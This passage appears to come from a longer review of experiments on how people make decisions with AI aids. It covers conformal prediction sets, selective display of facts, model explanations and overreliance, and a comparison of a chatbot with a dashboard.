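A person who guesses loses most of the benefit of the set when it grows from two answers to ten, while a perfect checker loses nothing. Raising coverage to 99% by going from two answers to four helps the perfect checker and harms the other two. The best length therefore depends on how well people can tell the answers apart, which only experiments with people can measure.

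### People choosing from prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment of this kind. The researchers recruited 450 people online for three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to, such as a company or a sports team. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the classifier's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told participants what that coverage was.

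| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's first answer correct | 83% | 67% | 91% |
| Right answer among the top three | 95% | 94% | 98% |
| Average length of the conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Gain from three answers over no help, in standard deviations | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Gain from conformal set over three answers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

In every task, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with a fixed list of three answers. The conformal sets may have helped because they were shorter and so contained fewer wrong answers. People may also have learned that a single answer meant the classifier was sure and a long list meant they should look harder. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A fourth group with a fixed list of two answers would have helped, because its lists would have been about as short as the conformal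 sets but would not have shown how sure the classifier was.

In the emotion task, participants often missed the right answer when it was among those shown. With three answers, they were right 55.4% of the time. Guessing among the three would have given 31%, and always picking the right answer when it was shown would have given 94%. With conformal sets, participants were right 59.1% of the time. Both results are below the 67% they would have reached by always taking the classifier's first answer, but the display did not show which answer came first. People with conformal sets also did worse than the classifier alone in the task with names, though in the object task even people without help did better than the classifier.

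No group saw only the classifier's first answer, so the trial doesn't show whether several outputs are better than one. Cresswell and colleagues mention an earlier study that compared the two, but its researchers had chosen images on which the first answer was wrong, which gave the sets an advantage.

In a follow-up on the emotion task, the researchers kept the classifier and the coverage the same but built the sets less efficiently, which raised their average length from 2.49 to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. This drop is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the extra answers did harm in the strict sense. People did about as well as before with sets of any given length, but they received fewer sets with a single answer, which were the easiest to use.

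Compared with no help, the sets made people significantly faster only in the task with names. The participants were members of the public who learned the right answer after every choice, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn it or may never find out.

### What a prediction set leaves out

A doctor with a calibrated probability for each diagnosis can weigh those probabilities against the harm a mistake would do. A 3% chance of a blood clot may justify a scan, because a missed clot can kill. A prediction set shows only which diagnoses passed the cut-off. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a prediction set therefore does not determine what a sensible person should do, except for someone who wants to limit the worst possible outcome. That person can find the worst result of each action across the diagnoses in the set and choose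 the action whose worst result is least bad.

People use sets in different ways. In an image-labelling study that Hullman and colleagues cite, some participants chose a label and then checked whether it was in the set. Others started from the set and considered only the labels in it. In another study, clinicians used sets to rule dangerous conditions in or out. People who check their own answers may need a long set to avoid rejecting a good answer, while people who start from the set may do better with a short one.

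Coverage is also an average, and it can hide large differences between cases. Suppose 90% of patients are easy to diagnose, and the set contains the right answer for 99% of them but for only 59% of the rest. Overall coverage is still 95%. Hullman and colleagues note that some published papers describe such sets as "personalized". A doctor who likewise assumes that the 95% applies to each patient will trust the set too much for the hardest patients, who are most likely to need a second opinion.

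The set also doesn't reflect information the classifier wasn't given. The breathless patient can illustrate one of Hullman and colleagues' models of how people use sets. Suppose the doctor has noticed a swollen leg and thinks a clot is 50% likely. If the set leaves out the clot and the doctor takes the 95% figure at face value, the doctor lowers the estimate to 5%, even though the classifier had no information about the leg. Without the set, this doctor would probably have ordered the scan.

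Prediction sets are most likely to omit rare answers. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) examines plant identification, where photographs of common species are plentiful but some endangered species have only a handful. A method can reach 95% coverage overall while regularly omitting the rare species, because they make up so few of the cases. Requiring 95% coverage for each species separately can make the sets very large. Calculating the cut-off for a species then takes at least 19 held-out photographs of it. With 18, the cut-off would be the 19th lowest of 18 scores, which doesn't exist, so the species has to go into every set. If 400 species had too few photographs, every set would have at least 400 names.

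Ding and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, dividing the classifier's probability for an answer by how common that answer is. If 0.1% of breathless patients have a clot, a probability of 3% is 30 times the usual rate. If 12% have asthma, a probability of 12% is no higher than usual. The clot would therefore go into the set before asthma. Designers can also give extra weight to answers they want to include, such as dangerous diseases. The drawback is that some common answers drop out or the sets get longer.

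### Choosing what to show

Another approach is to decide for each case which facts or outputs are worth showing. Horvitz and Barry's method for Space Shuttle displays weighs the value of showing each reading against the time needed to read it. To find that value, the computer works out what an expert would do after seeing the readings already on the screen, and what the expert would do after seeing one more. It then compares the two actions using all the readings and a model of what could be wrong.

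For example, the readings on the screen might suggest a 30% chance of a leak during an engine burn. Continuing with a real leak loses 100 points and stopping for a false alarm loses 20. Stopping has an expected loss of 14 and continuing 30, so the engineer would stop. The computer also has a trend which suggests that a sensor has failed, and this lowers the chance of a leak to 5%. With the trend, stopping has an expected loss of 19 and continuing 5, so showing it is worth 14 points. If the trend takes four seconds to read and each second loses a point, the net value is 10. If it takes twenty seconds, the net value is −6 and the display should leave it out.

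Horvitz and Barry also proposed a version for people who would not act as an expert would. It needs a model of what a trainee would conclude from each display. Instructors built this model by removing from the expert's model the distinctions that trainees don't know. The system that went into service at Mission Control in 1993 was simpler. It listed likely faults and recommended actions, and engineers could still open any reading they wanted. Horvitz and Barry report that users were enthusiastic, but they do not compare users' decisions with and without the system.

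Huang, Lennon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Information Sub-Selection for Decision Support*, replaced the experts' models with learning. Their program estimates the right answer from past cases, and separately learns to imitate the decision maker by observing its decisions with different sets of facts. It can then search for the facts that should lead to the best decision in each new case. The method outperformed the alternatives, but the decision makers were simulations and a language model. In the test of overload, the researchers programmed the simulated expert to become less certain with every added fact. The result shows that the program can find a good subset of facts when overload exists, but it isn't evidence that overload exists in people.

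Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, found that showing fewer facts could help even a reader with no limit on how many they can use. In a simulation without human participants, using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, showing up to ten facts about each home, chosen by a program, led to better estimates than showing all 43. The program has access to each home's full record, so it can withhold facts that would mislead the reader about that home.

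### Tests of selective display with people

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) tested people in *Should I stay or should I show?*. Their program decides when to show a classifier's advice, based on how often people go wrong with and without it. For example, it would show the advice for a kind of email that people misjudge 30% of the time without it and 20% with it, but hide it for a kind they misjudge 10% of the time without it and 15% with it. People can't judge the same email afresh a second time, so the program learns from different people who judged it with and without advice.

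The researchers first applied the program to data from earlier experiments. People sorting emails into genuine and fraudulent were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always saw it. The advice was a single label, so having too much to read is unlikely to explain the drop. People may have followed the label when it was wrong. Showing the advice only on the cases the program selected, with a limit of 30%, would have raised accuracy to about 81%. When people identified blurry or noisy images, conformal sets raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and leaving out a few of the sets added only about one point.

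Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two new experiments with 545 people in total. Each person judged 20 emails or images and could get advice on at most 6 or 14 of them. For half of the people, the program decided when to show the advice, and the others asked for it themselves. With images, people were right 80% of the time when the program decided and 77% when they asked. With emails, the two groups did not differ significantly (82% and 83%), possibly because people followed the advice on emails less often when they hadn't asked for it (85% of the time, compared with 96%).

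These experiments compare two ways of choosing what advice to show. No group always saw the advice and no group never saw it, so the experiments can't show that selective display is better than always or never showing it. They do show that more advice can help, since people with a limit of 14 images were right 83% of the time, compared with 74% for those with a limit of 6.

The system in *Context-aware Adaptive Visualizations for Critical Decision Making* (Lopez-Cardona, Masias Bruns and colleagues, 2025) adapts the display to the person instead of the case. It estimates mental workload from bodily signals and adjusts a dashboard of charts to suit. In a study with 120 people, it improved task performance. This is promising, but high workload doesn't always mean the display is too full. A doctor may be working hard because the patient is unusual, and that could be a bad time to simplify the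 screen.

### When the filter hides what mattered

Every method of this kind depends on a model of which facts matter. Horvitz and Barry's display gives a reading value only if it would change the recommended action, and their model can determine this only for the faults it includes. A reading that points to a fault missing from the model may therefore look worthless. Horvitz and Barry recognised that their models could be incomplete, and wanted future versions to estimate when a human was likely to know better.

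Readers can also misunderstand why a program shows some facts and leaves out others. Guo and Spiess distinguish between people who consider how the facts were selected and people who take them at face value. Suppose a program shows the colour of a house's walls only when the foundations are cracked. A buyer who knows this rule can infer the crack, while a buyer who doesn't learns only the colour. Guo and Spiess prove that a display designed for people who consider the selection can be arbitrarily bad for those who don't, and they recommend designing for people who take the facts at face value.

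Average accuracy can hide the harm a filter does to a small group of patients. Suppose doctors make mistakes with 10% of patients when they see the full record. A filter lowers this to 6% for most patients, but raises it to 60% for the 2% of patients whose crucial fact it hides. The overall error rate falls to about 7%, so the filter would probably look successful in a trial. But if mistakes with those few patients are twenty times as harmful as other mistakes, the filter more than doubles the total harm. A trial with 200 patients would include only about four of them, too few to reveal the problem.

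Horvitz and Barry's milder option was to colour the most valuable readings and leave the rest on the screen. An engineer who suspects an unusual fault can then find the evidence without knowing which readings to ask for. Highlighting also has risks. A hurried engineer may read only the coloured figures, and the radiologists in Zheng's study overlooked more in the unmarked parts of an image when the marks were poor.

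## Experiments on showing people how a model reached its output

Instead of hiding information, a designer can add an explanation. A classifier that puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 80% might also list the test results behind that figure and how much each one counted. This gives people more to read about the same answer, unlike a prediction set, which gives them more answers to consider. Designers usually hope that people who can see a model's reasoning will follow it when it is sound and overrule it when it isn't. But explanations take attention to read and can make a wrong answer look well founded.

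### Predicting apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this hope in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants predicted the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York, most of them with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway.

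The researchers varied whether the model used two of these facts or all eight, and whether people saw its formula or only its prediction. The formula with two facts was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The longer formula kept these three numbers and added a term for each of the other six facts. For nearly all the apartments in the test, both formulas gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Every group that had a model therefore received the same advice, and differences between those groups came from how the researchers presented the model. Another group had no model.

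In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised predicting the prices of ten apartments, learning the real price after each, and then predicted the prices of twelve more. For each of the twelve, people who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then made their own. The table shows the average results for the first ten of these twelve, which had ordinary layouts.

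| | Two facts, formula shown | Eight facts, formula shown | Two facts, formula hidden | Eight facts, formula hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Distance of own prediction from the model's | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
| Error in predicting the real price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |

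The model's average error on these apartments was about $180,000. People with a model predicted prices much more accurately than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. Seeing the formula did not make their predictions more accurate.

People who saw the long formula were the worst at guessing what the model would predict, even though two of the other groups had no formula at all. Long calculations produce mistakes, as Iselin's experiment on investments showed. But people could have safely ignored six of the terms here, because the short formula, which used only bathrooms and square feet, gave the same rounded prediction for all ten apartments. Nobody told them this, and the extra terms made them worse at the task. This is harm in the strict sense, though mainly to predicting the model. Their error in predicting the real price was only about $16,000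 larger than the best group's, a difference of roughly 1% of the average price.

The last two apartments had too many bathrooms for their size. One was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued the invented apartment at about $1.5 million. Anyone who noticed the odd layout had a good reason to estimate a lower price.

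Researchers call this the broken leg problem, after the example of a model that accurately predicts how often someone will go to the movies each week. A person who knows that the moviegoer has just broken a leg should overrule the model. Noticing such cases is the most useful thing a person can add to a model that is usually more accurate than they are.

People who saw the formula were worse at this. For the invented apartment, the two groups with a visible formula gave average prices of $1.48 million and $1.38 million, compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million for the groups without one. The invented apartment has no true price, but the model's price was clearly too high. The real apartment sold for $649,000, and the model had predicted over $1 million. People with a model made larger errors on the real apartment's price than people without one, and those who could see the formula made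 the largest errors. The effect of seeing the formula is less certain for this apartment, because the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction.

In the second experiment, the researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical American ones and tested 750 new people. The results were nearly the same as in the first experiment, so unfamiliarity with New York prices does not explain them.

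Other experiments have also found that people with a model do better than people alone but worse than the model alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments that each compared people, an AI system and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than that benchmark where people outperformed the AI, but worse where the AI outperformed people, as in the apartment experiments. The meta-analysis does not show that too much information caused the losses, since people can also reject good advice because they trust their own judgment too much.

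### Overload, anchoring or overreliance

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. They call this information overload, meaning too much detail on the screen competing for attention, not too much to hold in working memory.

In the strict sense, the formula caused overload for the unusual apartments, just as causal diagrams did for familiar choices. Shortening the formula could help if its length is the problem, but not if people trust a formula more because they can follow it.

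The length of the formula was probably not the main problem, because the long formula did not do more harm than the short one. People who saw the short formula settled on the highest price for the invented apartment, $1.48 million, compared with $1.38 million for people who saw the long one. The order was the same in the second experiment, at $146,000 and $136,000. Across all four groups, the number of facts in the model had no significant effect on how far people moved from its price in the first experiment, and a barely significant effect in the second.

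This order fits better with anchoring, the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust it too little. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess of the model's prediction while they decided on their own price. People with the short formula could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million, so they started high. Those without a formula seem to have assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and started from a better number.

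In the third experiment, about 1,000 people first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments without a model, then revised each estimate after seeing the model's prediction. Seeing the formula no longer made people worse at correcting the unusual prices. This result fits anchoring, since everyone now started from their own estimate. It also fits distraction, because people had already looked at each apartment's layout before a formula could draw their attention away.

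The fourth experiment came closer to separating the two. It had 800 participants and used only the model with two facts. The researchers left out the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, so there was no guess to anchor on. They also showed half the participants a message that marked the unusual apartments as possible outliers. One was the invented apartment from before, and the other had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

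| Average price people gave | Model's prediction | Formula shown | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, with warning | $1.5 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, with warning | $1.1 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

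Without the warning, people who saw the formula set prices about $110,000 higher than people who didn't. Anchoring on one's own guess therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though people may have anchored on the model's prediction. With the warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and was small and statistically insignificant for the other apartment.

The researchers take this as support for overload, because a warning draws attention to what the formula had kept people from noticing. That is plausible, but a warning should also help people who had noticed the three bathrooms and trusted the model anyway, since it gives them a reason to doubt the model. The fourth experiment is therefore clearer evidence of how to prevent the mistake than of why people made it.

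The remaining explanation is overreliance. A visible formula could make people trust the model more in general, in which case they should also have stayed closer to it on ordinary apartments. The evidence on this conflicts. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula were further from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments, by about $160,000 on average compared with $148,000 for the others. The third experiment found the opposite. It measured how far people moved towards the model with the formula

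weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

The weight is the fraction of the distance from a person's first estimate to the model's prediction that the person moves after seeing the prediction. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The average was 0.64 for people who saw a formula, and 0.55 and 0.60 in the two groups that saw only predictions. The planned comparison, between the short visible formula and the long hidden one, showed no significant difference, but the wider comparison between visible and hidden formulas showed a significant one.

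General trust in the model therefore does not explain the first experiment's result, but a narrower kind of overreliance still could. Someone who sees $1,050,000 listed beside "three bathrooms" knows where the price comes from and may stop asking whether it makes sense. People without the formula have to find their own reason for such a high price, and may notice that there isn't a good one.

An experiment could separate distraction from this kind of overreliance by replacing the formula with equally long text that doesn't explain the prediction, such as the history of the building. If people missed the odd layout as often as they did with the formula, distraction would be enough to explain the result, but if only the formula had this effect, its content would be the cause.

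Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, tested overreliance more directly. Overreliance is hard to measure because following a wrong prediction can be sensible. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, a person alone is right in 70%, and nothing in a case shows which of them to believe. The person does best by always following the model, even though this means repeating all its mistakes. It would therefore be wrong to count those mistakes as overreliance.

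Skirzynski and colleagues therefore accounted for people's prior beliefs and compared their decisions with those a rational person would have made with the same information. Interpretable models, whose reasoning people can follow, led to overreliance. The amount of overreliance varied even among models that seem equally easy to interpret, which suggests that the content of an explanation matters as well as how much people have to read. The study shows that visible reasoning can cause overreliance, but it can't show that this happened with the apartments.

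### Explaining a game-playing program

The apartment formulas fully described very simple models. More complicated models need other kinds of explanation, and designers often combine several. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds with 124 people who had no training in AI. Participants watched a program that had learned a simple strategy game by trial and error. On each turn, the program had to attack one of four objects, and participants guessed which one before they saw its choice.

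After each guess, one group saw maps highlighting the parts of the game that most affected the program's calculations. Another saw bars showing the program's estimates of the points it would win or lose from each kind of result, such as destroying an enemy fort. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The experiment covered 14 decisions.

At the end, all participants described how the program made its choices, and those who had seen both kinds of explanation did this significantly better than those who had seen neither. But in three of the 14 decisions, the group that saw both was the least accurate of the four at guessing the program's next move, and the group that saw no explanations was the most accurate.

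In one of these three decisions, the program attacked the enemy with the lowest health. One participant who had seen no explanations guessed this correctly and gave that reason. Participants who had seen all the explanations tried to consider more factors, such as the program's own health, and one wrote, "It was confusing all around". Using a single good cue worked better here than weighing several, as it did for Gigerenzer's simple rules.

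The three decisions are weak evidence by themselves. If explanations made no difference, the group with nothing would still come first and the group with everything last in about one decision in twelve. Across 14 independent decisions, this would happen three or more times in about 10% of experiments. The researchers also picked out these decisions after seeing the results.

The figures for time are more convincing. People had eight minutes for each decision after the first, and the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. In every decision, showing both explanations added more time than the sum of the time added by the maps alone and the bars alone. This suggests that people spent time relating the two explanations to each other as well as reading them.

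More explanation may still have been worth the effort in some situations. All four groups did badly at predicting the program's choices when these seemed strange, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest. In one such decision, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong, while some people who had seen both explanations combined them to reach the right answer. In four easier decisions, at least three quarters of the people without an explanation were right. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggest letting people ask for explanations when they need them.

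The kind of complexity matters too. In 2019 Lage and colleagues gave people sets of if-then rules and asked them to work out what a model would predict. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' summary, performance depended on both the size of the rule set and the number of newly defined concepts, or "cognitive chunks". For example, a rule might mention a "frail patient", which another line defines as someone over 80 with low blood pressure. The reader has to find the definition and remember it while applying the rule. Lage and colleagues found that new concepts affected performance more than repeating the same facts in several rules did. This fits Iselin's point that variety is harder to process than repetition.

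### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

A language model could reduce information overload by letting people ask for the information they need. A manager who wants to know why a machine stopped can ask about that machine and skip the rest of the factory's data. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model chatbot with a dashboard, a screen of charts and tables that users can filter. The study tested 134 people who make decisions in manufacturing and related industries. Half used the chatbot and half used the dashboard, both with the same data from an imaginary factory.

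Each person did three tasks, which needed progressively more information. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| Task | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93 | 86 |
| Middle | 87 | 83 |
| Hardest | 47 | 50 |

The chatbot had a clear advantage only in the easiest task. Across all three tasks, its lead was less than three points and not significant. It also saved time in the less demanding tasks, but the saving shrank as the tasks became harder.

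A likely reason is that a dashboard keeps many figures visible at once, while a chatbot gives one answer at a time. Someone who needs to compare six machines has to remember the earlier answers or scroll back to them. A chatbot can reduce the information on the screen and still increase how much the user has to remember. Using a chatbot also makes answers harder to check, because the user sees the model's account of the data instead of the data itself. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A newer model that combined the figures itself might do better on the hardest task.

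As with Iselin's investment calculations, the sharp fall in scores between the easiest and hardest tasks is not an effect of overload, because people could not have solved the harder tasks with less information. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness may have lowered the last scores or practice may have raised them.

In every task, people with the chatbot reported less mental workload, a measure that combines effort, frustration and similar feelings. In the hardest task, however, they were no more accurate. A company that asked only how demanding the work felt would choose the chatbot for its most difficult decisions, even though it would not make those decisions more accurate.

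How the chatbot compares with the dashboard may also depend on users' skill with data, which the averages don't show. Among people who rated their data skills as low, those with the chatbot scored about 12 points higher than those with the dashboard, but there was no reliable difference among the others. This fits the finding that simpler hospital tables helped less numerate patients most. However, the planned comparison between the most and least skilled users was not significant, so the pattern needs another test.

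### Summaries and longer answers

Language models can also help people keep track of what they have read. In Quan and Chin (2026), *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, participants chose between two options by uncovering facts about them one at a time. They could type notes into an assistant and ask it for a summary. Some people got a "gist" summary, a short statement of the overall picture, while others got a "verbatim" summary that kept the details. For comparison, people also made choices without the assistant.

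The main experiment had 54 participants. Each option had 25 facts, which the researchers weighted by importance, and the better option was the one with the higher weighted total. Participants started with 120 points, lost 3 for each fact they uncovered and earned 50 for choosing the better option. The most important facts sometimes came early, and otherwise the order was random.

People chose the better option more often with the assistant, by roughly 18 percentage points, and the benefit was greatest when the facts came in random order. They also uncovered about nine more facts. Each fact uncovered took 3 points off their score, so they lost about 28 points, while an 18-point rise in the chance of winning 50 points adds only 9 on average. People using the assistant therefore finished with fewer points, unless they also earned more of the bonus for naming the most valuable facts. Uncovering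 nine extra facts would be well worth the time when choosing a medical treatment, but not when choosing a toaster.

After each summary, the assistant also asked people what mattered most to them or what they still needed to know. This question may have helped as much as the summary. A comparison group that got the question but no summary would show how much each contributed.

The two kinds of summary were about equally helpful overall. The gist did better when the facts came in random order, and people who received it felt more confident in their information. Quan and Chin also associate the gist with less unnecessary searching, but the evidence is thin. When the facts came in a structured order, 44% of people with the gist and 42% of people with the details stopped searching at about the right point, which is almost no evidence of a difference in a sample this small.

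Both kinds of summary had the same 150-token limit, a little over 100 words, so the experiment does not test whether long answers make decisions worse. Steyvers and colleagues studied length more directly in 2025 by asking people how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Like Slovic's handicappers, these people were overconfident, which can happen even when readers have no difficulty processing the text.

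Quan and Chin review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Some found that explanations helped people rely on AI when they should. Many others found little effect on accuracy, and several found that explanations increased overreliance by making advice seem credible whether or not it was right.

### A theory of when explanations do harm

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, try to account for such conflicting results. They propose that explanations make people question their own judgment, which uses up mental capacity and weakens their sense of control. In their account, people stop engaging with the decision if their sense of control becomes weak enough. An explanation could therefore help someone who is rested but harm the same person after an hour's work.

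Their model describes the sense of control, A, as rising or falling at a rate that depends on the amount of explanation, I:

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI².

Here μ₀ is the rate at which the sense of control recovers without any explanation. The term βI is the ordinary cost of processing an explanation, and γI² makes the cost grow faster as explanations get longer. Random changes in attention also push A up and down, but its average after time t is

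A₀ e^(μ(I)t),

where A₀ is the starting level. Suppose that μ₀ is 0.10 per minute, and that β and γ are both 0.05. At I = 1 the costs exactly cancel the recovery and the average stays level. At I = 2 the rate is −0.20, so the average sense of control falls by 63% in five minutes. People with more working memory can let it fall further before they give up.

Margondai and Mouloua then simulated different policies for giving explanations. The best policy gave explanations while the simulated person's sense of control was high and withheld them when it was low. It did better than always giving the most or the least explanation.

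This result depends on an assumption about decision quality. The model sets quality equal to

Q = Q_max · I · exp(−β_Q I²),

which rises with the amount of explanation and then falls. The inverted U is therefore part of the model from the start, and the simulations can't be evidence that it exists. The formula for the sense of control also has an odd consequence. With no explanation, the average grows by about 10% a minute in the example, and after an hour it would be 400 times its starting level. People's answers on a rating scale can't grow like that.

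An experiment could test the theory's predictions, for example that people will stop using an AI system sooner when it explains more, and that people with less working memory will stop first. It would need to measure the accuracy of decisions as well as how long people used the system, because someone who stops using a poor system may decide better alone.

A more practical approach is to study how each piece of information affects the person deciding. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) took this approach to sepsis treatment. They observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat difficult cases. The screens the physicians used showed different combinations of eight kinds of information from AI, such as unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan.

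On one screen, the physician chose a treatment plan and then saw the patient's estimated risk of needing a further drug under that plan, and how often doctors had chosen the plan for similar patients. Some kinds of information helped physicians resolve contradictions in the case, while others led them to consider alternatives or prefer a particular plan. Physicians valued information that fitted the part of the decision they were working on and added to what they already knew.

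The study concerns how physicians reason and what they find useful, so it does not show whether they treated patients better. It may still help explain why the number of items on a screen is such a poor predictor of their effect. The recommended plan may be worth reading for a physician who is still undecided, but a distraction for one who has already ordered the treatment and wants to know whether anything in the case contradicts it.
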